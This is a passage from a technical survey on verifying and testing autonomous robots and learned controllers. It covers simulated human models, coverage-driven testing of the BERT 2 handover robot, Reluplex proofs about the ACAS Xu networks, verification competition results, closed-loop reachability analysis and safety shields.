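The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is true of shared goals but not of the robot's own duties. A robot cannot guarantee that a resident swallows a pill, but it could guarantee to call a carer if the resident has not confirmed taking the pill by six o'clock. That property can hold whatever the resident does, provided the robot and the telephone work. Properties 2, 6 and 7 in the NuSMV study are similar because they hold for every sequence of sensor readings in the model.

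Some newer systems for mixed teams let a person make the final decision. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype robot for hospital emergency departments. It collects patients' symptoms and vital signs, applies rules written by clinicians and suggests diagnoses and tests, but a clinician makes the final judgement. Konios and Goncharov, in *Designing and Verifying Computational Models for Human-agent Teamwork in Future Cities*, propose checking joint plans for people, drones and rescue robots before anyone carries them out, and letting a human override the system's task assignments. Both designs make the software easier to verify, but the outcome still depends on whether the person notices a bad suggestion.

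### Obedient, free or fallible

Shared goals still matter, and researchers model the person in three main ways when checking them. Suppose the robot reminds the resident up to three times to take the medicine, and the goal is for the resident to take it. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Model of the resident | Does the resident take the medicine? |
|---|---|
| Follows rules: always obeys a reminder | Yes, in every run |
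| Chooses freely: may obey or ignore each one | Not in every run |
| Random: obeys each one with probability 0.7 | With probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 |

Modelling the person as someone who follows the rules helps to find faults in the robot or the procedure. If the medicine goes untaken even when the resident cooperates fully, the design is wrong. But such a model can leave out the situations that matter most. In one part of Webster and colleagues' model, the resident always accepts when the robot offers to watch television together, so the search never tests that rule with a resident who refuses.

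Modeling the resident's actions as free choices gives the strongest guarantees, but it does not distinguish a resident who ignores one reminder in a thousand from one who ignores them all.

A random model can distinguish those two residents, and it can include tiredness. If the chance of obeying falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3 as the evening goes on, the probability of success drops from 0.973 to 0.895. Livia Lestingi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano model the fatigue of people who work with service robots, for example in hospitals, and estimate the chance of success by statistical model checking. In a common model of fatigue, a rested person who walks for time $t$ reaches a level of

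$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where 0 is rested, 1 is exhausted and λ is how quickly the person tires. After two minutes, a patient with λ = 0.005 per second is at 0.45, while one with λ = 0.01 is at 0.70. A robot that sets its pace for the first patient could exhaust the second, so the result is only as good as the measurement of λ. Missed reminders may also not be independent, like the aircraft sensor's misses in fog, since a resident who has fallen asleep will miss all three.

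### Evidence from real people

Few of these models have been tested against human behaviour. The list of activities came from the robot-house records, but that doesn't test whether the model predicts what people do. Webster and colleagues suggest testing the model by comparing the replayed 21 hours with the real robot's behaviour over the same period, and redesigning it if the verified properties turn out to be false, but they report no results from such a test.

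Astronauts may be easier to model than residents because they train for set procedures. *Formal verification of astronaut-rover teams for planetary surface operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies the Brahms method to astronauts. But trained people still make mistakes. NASA researchers used Stocker's definition of Brahms to build a second verification tool. One of its case studies was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed and its trained crew lost control.

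People may stop using a robot at home. Koay and colleagues cite a study by de Graaf and others that placed 70 robots in homes for six months and examined why some people refused or abandoned them. None of the residents modelled in Brahms can switch the robot off permanently, so the proofs don't cover households that do.

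## A robot handing over a table leg: testing guided by coverage

BERT 2, a humanoid torso with two arms at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. Researchers tested its code in simulation. They also compared a formal model of the handover with handovers involving real people, a check that the home-robot models lacked.

The person asks for a leg. The robot picks one up, holds it out and says it is ready, and the person replies that they are too. The robot then checks whether the person's head points towards the leg (gaze), whether their hand is on or near it (location) and whether they are pulling on it (pressure). It lets go only if all three checks pass. Otherwise it keeps the leg, and if it waits too long it gives up.

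### The four parts of a testbench

Chip designers have a similar testing problem, because a chip's many blocks are all active at once, like a robot's programs, and nobody can try every combination. Many use coverage-driven verification, which means measuring what the tests have exercised and aiming new tests at the gaps. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, applied the method to BERT 2. They surrounded the robot's code with a four-part testbench.

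| Part | What it does for BERT 2 |
|---|---|
| Test generator | Produces a list of things for a simulated person to do |
| Driver | Moves the simulated head and hand, and sends the person's signals |
| Checker | Runs a monitor for each requirement, which passes or fails the test automatically |
| Coverage collector | Records which code ran and which monitors had something to check |

The tests act on the simulated person, and the robot's code responds to what its simulated sensors report. Tests are therefore less likely to give the code a combination of inputs that could never occur in practice.

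The researchers measured three kinds of coverage. Code coverage is the share of the program's 200 or so statements that the tests ran. Assertion coverage is the share of monitors that the tests triggered. Situation coverage, which they added in a later study, is the share of combinations of human behaviour and robot response that occurred.

### One test from generation to verdict

One requirement is that if gaze, pressure and location are right, the robot releases the leg. To generate a test for it, the researchers modelled the handover as timed automata and had the model checker Uppaal find a run in which the sensors are right and the robot lets go. They then removed the robot's own steps, which left these for the person, slightly simplified:

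```
send signal "activate robot"
wait 2 seconds
wait for signal "handover is starting"
send signal "human is ready"
wait 0.5 seconds
stay on task, with gaze, pressure and location right
```

The generator fills in the details at random. For "gaze right", it picks a head position and angle from the ranges that count as looking at the leg, and the driver moves the simulated head there. The robot's code reads the sensors and opens the hand. The monitor for this requirement starts when the sensors report that all three conditions are right, and passes the test if the robot releases the leg within 3 seconds. The coverage collector records that the code for releasing the leg has run.

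Another monitor starts whenever the code sends a command to close the robot's hand. It measures the distance between the robot's hand and the person's hand in the simulator and reports a failure if they are within 5 centimetres of each other.

The published table also lists the release requirement as true in Uppaal, but the printed formula states only that *some* run exists in which the sensors are right and the robot lets go. That is enough to generate a test, but not to prove the requirement, which concerns every run in which the sensors are right.

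### Random, constrained and model-based tests

Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared these model-based tests with two simpler kinds. Random tests put the person's actions in any order. Constrained tests are also random, but always begin by activating the robot properly. In 100 random and 100 constrained tests, the robot never reached the code for releasing the object. To reach that code, a test must send two signals in the right order and then produce the one sensor combination out of eight that permits a release. Four model-based tests triggered all five monitors.

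In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues added requirements about speed and collisions, which brought the number of monitors to 11.

| Result | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors triggered | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Tests in which the robot's hand exceeded 250 mm per second | 100 | 100 | 4 |
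| Tests in which the hand closed too near the person's | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests in which the robot hit the person at over 250 mm per second | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot broke the speed limit in every test, so any method would have found that fault. The collision was more serious, but it came up in a test aimed at a different requirement, and one collision in four tests is too little evidence that model-based tests are better at finding collisions. Only random tests found the robot's hand closing too near the person's.

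For situation coverage, the researchers listed 33 combinations of what the person does and how the robot responds. Thirteen of these should never occur if the code is correct. A hundred random tests reached 7 of the other 20. The researchers then aimed 340 model-based tests at the combinations still missing, and the two sets together reached all 20. Coverage-driven verification is meant to work this way, but it makes the comparison between random and model-based tests uneven, because the researchers already knew what the random tests had missed.

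### Simulated people with beliefs

To generate a test with Uppaal, someone has to write a suitable formula in temporal logic. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, used BDI agents instead. One agent plays the person and another plays the robot's code. A "meta" agent controls the test by giving the others beliefs. In simplified form, three of the plans are:

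```
meta agent:    +!control  : true  ← tell human "leg2"
human agent:   +!activate : leg2  ← tell robot "leg"
robot agent:   +!waiting  : leg   ← !grab_leg
```

The belief `leg2` allows the human agent to use its plan for requesting a leg, and the request sets off the robot agent's plan for grabbing one. The researchers run the agents once, record what they do, remove the robot's steps and fill in the details as before. Other beliefs produce other tests, such as one in which the person gets bored and walks off. The researchers selected some of the 32,768 possible sets of beliefs and generated 130 tests from them. People guided the selection in these experiments, but coverage results could guide it automatically.

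In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) then ran 160 tests from each of three methods on the full task of handing over up to four legs. The table shows how many tests violated each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | Uppaal | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or discard the leg in time | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the sensors show that the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
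| Keep the leg if they do not | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that BDI agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only the BDI tests exposed violations of the third requirement. But two failures are weak evidence. If each Uppaal test had the same 2-in-160 chance of exposing the fault, there would still have been a 13% chance that none did. The Uppaal tests also found three times as many timing failures, and random tests found most of the cases where the hand closed near the person.

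The BDI agents had a clearer advantage in effort, taking about 6 hours to write compared with 10.5 for the Uppaal model. Their tests reached 92% of the code, the highest coverage of any test.

In a second scenario, a home robot shared a flat with a small dog, and all three methods gave similar results. The robot fell over when it collided with the dog and could not get up, which ended its task. A fault like this hides later faults in the run, so engineers need to fix it before they can learn much from further tests.

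### When the model, the simulator and people disagree

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, checked the same requirement in three ways and treated any disagreement between the results as a sign that at least one of their descriptions was wrong. The requirement was that 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% for a research prototype. They estimated the success rate with a model in the probabilistic model checker PRISM, with the simulator, and in experiments where ten volunteers each took part in ten handovers.

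| Stage | PRISM model | Simulator | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | almost 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | (not repeated) |

The first mismatch was between the model and the simulator, where the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person could take it. The model did not allow for this. The researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg 3 times. The model was therefore wrong to leave out drops, and the simulator made them far too common.

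The volunteers' handovers also failed because the robot missed a gentle pull or lost track of the leg's position. When the researchers put the measured error rates into the model, it *still* gave almost 100%. The modelled robot could read its sensors again and again until all three were right, so a single wrong reading did little harm. But the measured rates were for whole handovers, not single readings. The researchers changed the model to allow one reading per handover, then added dropped legs and a rare software crash. The result is close to a simple product of the chances that pressure sensing, location sensing, the grip and the software each work:

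$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first three numbers come from the volunteers' own handovers, so the model was almost bound to give about 88%. The researchers also tuned the simulator to the same data, partly by trial and error. An independent check would need new volunteers. With only a hundred handovers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 93%, which is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one.

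The most important safety rule, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready, had the least evidence to support it. The volunteers had practised and were trying to cooperate, so they were ready every time and never tested the rule. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the rule would hold, but the person in its model was always ready too. The rule passed all 53 checks in the simulator, but the monitor relied on the sensors to determine whether the person was ready, so it could not detect a release caused by a faulty sensor.

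### How many tests a BDI program needs

BERT 2's control program has only a few states, whereas Winikoff and Cranefield's BDI program with 42 plans has trillions of paths. We can count these paths one level at a time. Suppose each goal has two plans, and each plan can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways. The agent can choose either plan first. That plan may succeed, or it may fail in any of $f$ ways before the other succeeds, so the goal can succeed in $2s(1+f)$ ways. The goal fails only if both plans fail, which can happen in $2f^2$ ways.

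A plan at the lowest level is a single action, so $s = f = 1$ and the goal above it can succeed in 4 ways and fail in 2. A plan at the next level has two such goals, with an action before, between and after them. It can succeed in $4^2 = 16$ ways and fail in 31, so the goal above it can succeed in $2 \times 16 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ ways.

| Levels of goals | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
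| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 6.3 trillion | 18 trillion |

Many of these paths are unlikely because they require several actions to fail. With two levels, only 426 of the 2,946 paths have two or fewer failed actions.

*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses a weaker criterion that only requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once. For the three-level program, 141 tests are enough, compared with at most 122 for an ordinary program of similar size with a realistic amount of error handling. By this measure, testing a BDI program is feasible, and this one is only slightly harder to test than ordinary code.

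However, this criterion is weaker than the MC/DC coverage in DO-178C, and it doesn't account for what the agent did earlier. Winikoff and Cranefield counted whole paths because a plan may work differently after an earlier plan has failed. For example, an agent that tries the bus after walking to the station starts from a different place than one that tries the bus first.

Testers of agents built on language models face the same problem, often without a fixed program whose paths they could count. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a path as the sequence of actions and tools that an agent uses. It estimates the total number of paths with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If tests produce $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ occur exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

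$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

For example, if testers see 40 different paths, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimated total is 60, so the tests have covered about two-thirds. The estimate will be far too low if most paths are very rare, as they are in Winikoff and Cranefield's program. If actions seldom fail in the tests, testers would keep seeing the same few paths and could conclude that they had covered nearly everything.

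### What clean runs show

Even a long series of tests without a failure only limits how often failures can occur. If each run independently fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 runs, this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For $n$ runs without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$. Each simulated handover took 69 seconds, so 3,000 runs would take about 58 hours on one computer.

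BERT 2's program crashed once in Webster and colleagues' 500 final simulations, because its motion planner did not respond in time, and never crashed in the 100 handovers with volunteers. Those 100 handovers are too few to rule out the same fault in the real robot. If it crashed once in every 500 handovers on average, it would still have an 82% chance of completing 100 in a row without a crash.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. The Remote Agent had passed over 300 hours of system-level tests before it deadlocked in flight. Coverage-driven tests deliberately differ from real use by concentrating on rare situations, so the 50 timing failures in 160 Uppaal tests do not mean that nearly a third of handovers in a factory would be late. To estimate a failure rate, testers need a separate set of runs sampled from expected use. If they find a fault and change the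 program, they have to start counting again unless they can show that the change does not affect the earlier results.

Some teams therefore choose test scenarios based on hazards. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where GPS does not work and the drone may lose its radio signal. Its developers analysed what could go wrong, such as the drone flying into a wall, and used this analysis to derive safety requirements. They used laboratory experiments and a simulator that includes mines and people to work on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

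Testing this ability with ordinary flights would be inefficient. If the drone lost its signal once in every 100 flights, 3,000 flights would include only about 30 losses. Even if it returned safely every time, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails to return after fewer than about 1 in 10 losses.

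## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the difficulty of verifying learned policies

Programmers wrote the rules that BERT 2 and the other agents described so far follow. A learned policy instead comes from training, which adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs are good enough, and nobody knows what most of the individual weights are for. Even so, since 2017 researchers have proved properties of one such policy, a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

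### From a table to 45 networks

When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The designers calculated the best advisory for a large grid of situations and stored the results in a table of over 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to replace it that take up less than 3 megabytes.

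*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

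Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also produces advisories for every situation between two test cases, and any of those could be wrong. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties to prove. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

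Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction to the intruder in radians, ψ its relative heading in radians (π is exactly head-on), and the speeds are in feet per second. For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least 60 seconds.

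The property is exact, but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. At these speeds, they close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. A strong turn begun then would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Safety depends on earlier advisories, which this property does not cover.

### Two units and four cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It calculates a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, then outputs $\max(0, z)$. The unit is active when $z$ is positive and inactive when $z$ is negative. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

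An example adapted from Katz and colleagues uses a network with one input $x$ and two units. Unit 1 receives $x$, unit 2 receives $-x$, and the network's output $y$ is the sum of the two units' outputs. We want to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 for every $x$ from −1 to 1. Each unit can be active or inactive, which gives four cases.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible values of $x$ | Output | Highest output |
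|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 only | $x - x = 0$ | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | $-x$ | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Every additional unit can double the number of cases, so $n$ units give up to $2^n$. For 300 units that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many combinations are impossible, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to build a network that represents any logic puzzle of a standard hard kind. For instance, if $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

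$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly too.

Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues developed, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, by letting a unit's input and output disagree temporarily. Suppose we ask it for an $x$ from 0 to 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5:

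1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units' outputs, so Reluplex raises unit 1's output to 0.5.
3. Unit 1's input is still 0, which does not match. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. That input equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5 and unit 2's input becomes −0.5. Unit 2 correctly outputs 0, and every condition now holds.

Reluplex has found an answer without splitting either unit. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps calculating the range of values each unit can take, so it doesn't need to split a unit whose input must be positive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

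### From days to minutes

The table shows some of the original results. Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
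| 3. For an intruder ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 | 8 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | |
| 8. With large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network tested | 11 hours |

The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it.

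These times are out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. At 116 seconds per problem, the whole set could have taken at most six hours.

The most successful tools calculate bounds on a network's output and split only when the bounds are too loose. The two-unit network shows why good bounds matter. For $x$ from −1 to 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation gives a maximum of 2 for their sum. That is too loose to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, because it ignores the fact that the units are never both positive. A better method bounds each unit by a straight line. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z) \le (z+1)/2$, so

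$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 1$$

This proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, the errors in such bounds build up from layer to layer, so the tool splits the input range or a unit and calculates tighter bounds for each part. Graphics processors can work on many parts at once.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, solved 3,108. These totals do not measure how many real networks people can verify, because the entrants voted on which problems to include and many of the networks are small. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems chosen to be difficult.

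The tools can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool can report that a property holds without supplying a proof, so a mistake can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, just as proof assistants already check AI-written proofs in mathematics.

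Rounding also complicates verification. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the limit can change from one machine to another. Reluplex monitored its rounding errors but could not guarantee that they did not affect its results.

### No beliefs or guards

The properties of the rescue robot and the aircraft's Executive referred to beliefs, such as □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance). A network has no belief called `taxi_clearance`. Something in its hidden units may correspond to one, but nobody can assume so or read the reason for a decision from the network as they could from a plan's guard.

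The usual solution is to write properties that refer only to inputs and outputs. This works well for ACAS Xu because each input is a named physical quantity with a unit. Engineers can also write properties that compare two outputs. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and some of their properties require the estimate to change in the right direction when sensor readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about these networks.

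Checking properties of this kind can show that an advisory is wrong, but not whether a network gives a correct advisory for a good reason or by accident. Checking a BDI agent can partly show this, because the check covers the beliefs on which the agent acted.

### Inputs with thousands of dimensions

AJPF could list every percept that the satellite agent might receive, but a camera can produce far too many images to list. If each input could take only ten values, ACAS Xu's five inputs would have 100,000 combinations, while the 150,528 inputs of the largest image classifier in the competition would have $10^{150{,}528}$.

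Bounds help because they cover a whole region at once, however many points it contains. For images, researchers usually choose a small region around one photograph and prove that the classification stays the same within it. Katz and colleagues define this property, called local robustness, as

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network gives } x \text{ and } x' \text{ the same label}$$

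The left side means that no single input changes by more than δ.

Such regions are tiny compared with the changes a moving camera produces. In one set of competition problems about recognising objects indoors, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of these 100 problems, but a robot that drives forward a centimetre leaves the region.

Making a network more robust can also reduce its accuracy. One of the competition's networks, trained to be robust, classified 84% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify that only 66% of the test images would still be classified correctly when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range.

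Another approach is to replace the camera with a second network that draws images from a few numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the image network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs, like ACAS Xu. In 2026 the leading tools settled 20 of 21 problems about these networks, and in 12 of them they found that the estimate could fall outside the allowed range.

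This makes it possible to check many visibly different scenes instead of tiny variations on one photograph. However, the proof covers only scenes that the image network can generate, so it doesn't cover fog if the network never generates fog.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian

Property 3 is easy to write as a formula because "straight ahead" is a range of angles. People can recognise a pedestrian in an image, but nobody can write a similar formula for the arrays of pixels that show one, so they use a learned classifier.

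Local robustness needs no definition because it starts from a photograph that a person has labelled and requires the network to give nearby images the same label. The image-drawing network needs none either, because whoever asks it for a vehicle 20 metres away already knows the right answer. Both methods use examples in place of a definition, so the proof covers only situations close to those examples.

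For the remaining situations, the best available evidence is statistical. Engineers can test the classifier on new photographs, estimate how often it misses a pedestrian, and use that error rate in a probabilistic model of the whole vehicle. The result depends on whether the photographs resemble the places where the vehicle will drive and whether errors are independent, which is unlikely in consecutive video frames.

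### Errors that appear only in closed loop

A network's output affects its next input. If ACAS Xu advises a turn, the aircraft turns, and the network's next advisory is based on the new situation. A sequence of advisories might therefore lead to a collision even if each one looks reasonable.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that check the network and the machine together. A tool starts from a range of possible states and bounds the network's output over that range. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the machine could reach before the next decision, and repeats from there. This resembles the analysis of a hybrid automaton, with a network in place of the discrete rules.

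One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder that is 129 to 133 feet below it and 25 seconds away horizontally. The vertical gap must be over 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot follows each advisory but has some choice about how hard to accelerate.

| Initial descent in feet per second | Pilot makes the middle choice | Pilot makes the worst choice |
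|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, agreed on all eight results and took less than half a second for each.

The violations are less alarming than they seem. The check ends while the aircraft are still 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near collision. Some violations are also unavoidable because the benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and pulls up at that limit, it will be only 93 feet above the intruder after two seconds. If it starts at 25.5 feet per second, it will be 99.5 feet above. No network could have passed from those starting points, so only the violation at 22.5 feet per second could be evidence against these networks.

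Closed-loop tools handle much smaller networks than the tools that check a network in isolation. The controllers in the closed-loop benchmarks have at most about a thousand units and 12 inputs. At each step, the tools compute an enclosure that contains every state the machine can reach. Each enclosure also includes some states the machine could never reach, and this excess grows with every step. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs stay stable, but CORA's enclosure grows until it is useless. No tool has solved that benchmark, although JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting speeds. The set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

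A cruise-control benchmark shows how narrow the results are. All four tools proved that a car controlled by a neural network keeps a safe distance when the car in front slows down. The proof covers five seconds, for a follower that starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. KeYmaera's proof for a car that follows written rules covers any speed and any length of time.

Engineers can make verification easier by training the network with it in mind. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

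To cover unlimited time, researchers can look for an invariant, as in the proof about stacking blocks. They train a second network, called a safety certificate, that marks out a set $S$ of states. If $f(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under the learned controller, they must prove two things:

$$x \in S \Rightarrow x \text{ is safe} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \in S \Rightarrow f(x) \in S$$

A machine that starts in $S$ then stays safe forever, so verifying it does not require enclosing its states step by step. The competition included 12 such problems, on systems with two to six state variables. The leading tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. Another set of 80 problems uses a quantity that must fall as a small drone approaches its target, much like the score for misplaced blocks. Two tools settled all 80 problems.

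These proofs still assume that $f$ describes the real machine. In the drone problems, $f$ is itself a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion.

### Proofs that retraining invalidates

When programmers change one plan in a BDI program, they can often tell which properties the change might affect. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so no proof about the old network carries over to the new one. If the developers retrained the network that violated property 8, the new one might satisfy that property but violate another.

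Developers of small networks could now realistically repeat the proofs after every update, because the proofs need no human insight and all 186 ACAS Xu checks can be completed within six hours. Some tools can also verify a network for a range of weights, and the proof remains valid after retraining if the new weights stay within that range. Neither approach suits a network that keeps learning while in use, unless the system waits for a new proof before adopting each change. The new aviation standard for machine learning avoids this problem by covering only models that have finished learning.

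### A vehicle that inspects underwater pipes

Most real vehicles present several of these difficulties at once, so their developers combine several methods. The pipe-inspecting underwater vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe comes from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It is based on a low-cost robot called BlueROV and has to avoid obstacles as it follows a pipe or cable. It has no GPS and receives information slowly, and currents push it in ways its developers can only partly predict.

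| Problem | What the developers used |
|---|---|
| A network has to pick out objects in sonar images | Verification of the network |
| The network's output affects where the vehicle goes | Verification of parts of the closed loop, and simulation |
| Currents are unknown before the mission | Reachability calculations during the mission |
| Something may still go wrong | Runtime monitors and fault handling |
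| Someone has to judge all this evidence together | An assurance argument in goal-structuring notation |

The reachability calculations are the newest element here. A proof made before the mission has to cover every current the vehicle might meet, which can make the enclosure too large to be useful. A calculation made during the mission can start from the vehicle's latest estimate of its position and surroundings and cover only a short way ahead. The result is more precise, but the calculation has to finish in time for the vehicle to act on it, and it depends on the estimate being right.

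The combination still depends on its weakest part, the sonar network. If the network mistakes a rock for part of the pipe, the planner will follow the rock even though it is working as designed. Robustness checks would find this mistake only if it occurred on an image close to one they covered.

### Shielding

Engineers can put a verified layer of rules, called a shield, between a learned policy and the machine instead of verifying the policy itself. The shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The agent that stops the wheels in Safe-ROS is a simple example.

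The cruise-control rules could serve as a shield too. At 30 metres per second, with the limits used earlier, the follower needs a gap of about 79 metres. If a learned policy proposes to accelerate when the gap is 70, the shield brakes instead. At 90 metres the policy may do what it likes until the next check. More generally, if $S$ is a set of safe states and $f(x,a)$ is the state that follows when the machine takes action $a$ in state $x$, the shield applies the rule

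$$\text{allow } a \text{ in state } x \text{ only if } f(x,a) \in S$$

For this to work, every state in $S$ must have at least one allowed action, which engineers have to prove beforehand. They also have to choose $S$ so that the shield intervenes early enough. An aircraft shield that intervened only at the distances in property 3 would have less than a second to act.

The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds for policies of any size and still holds after retraining. For networks too large to verify, shielding is the most convincing answer to several of the difficulties above. However, a cautious shield may override good decisions and keep the machine from doing its task.

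A shield also needs accurate information about the machine's state. If the radar can be wrong by up to 5 metres, engineers can raise the required gap from 79 to 84 metres. But no margin helps if a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian. Like the agent with the faulty radar, the shield will then let the car continue. A separate sensor that detects any solid object, such as a laser scanner, reduces this risk because it does not need to recognise the object. It does not help with dangers that have to be recognised, such as a red traffic light.

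### Agents built on language models

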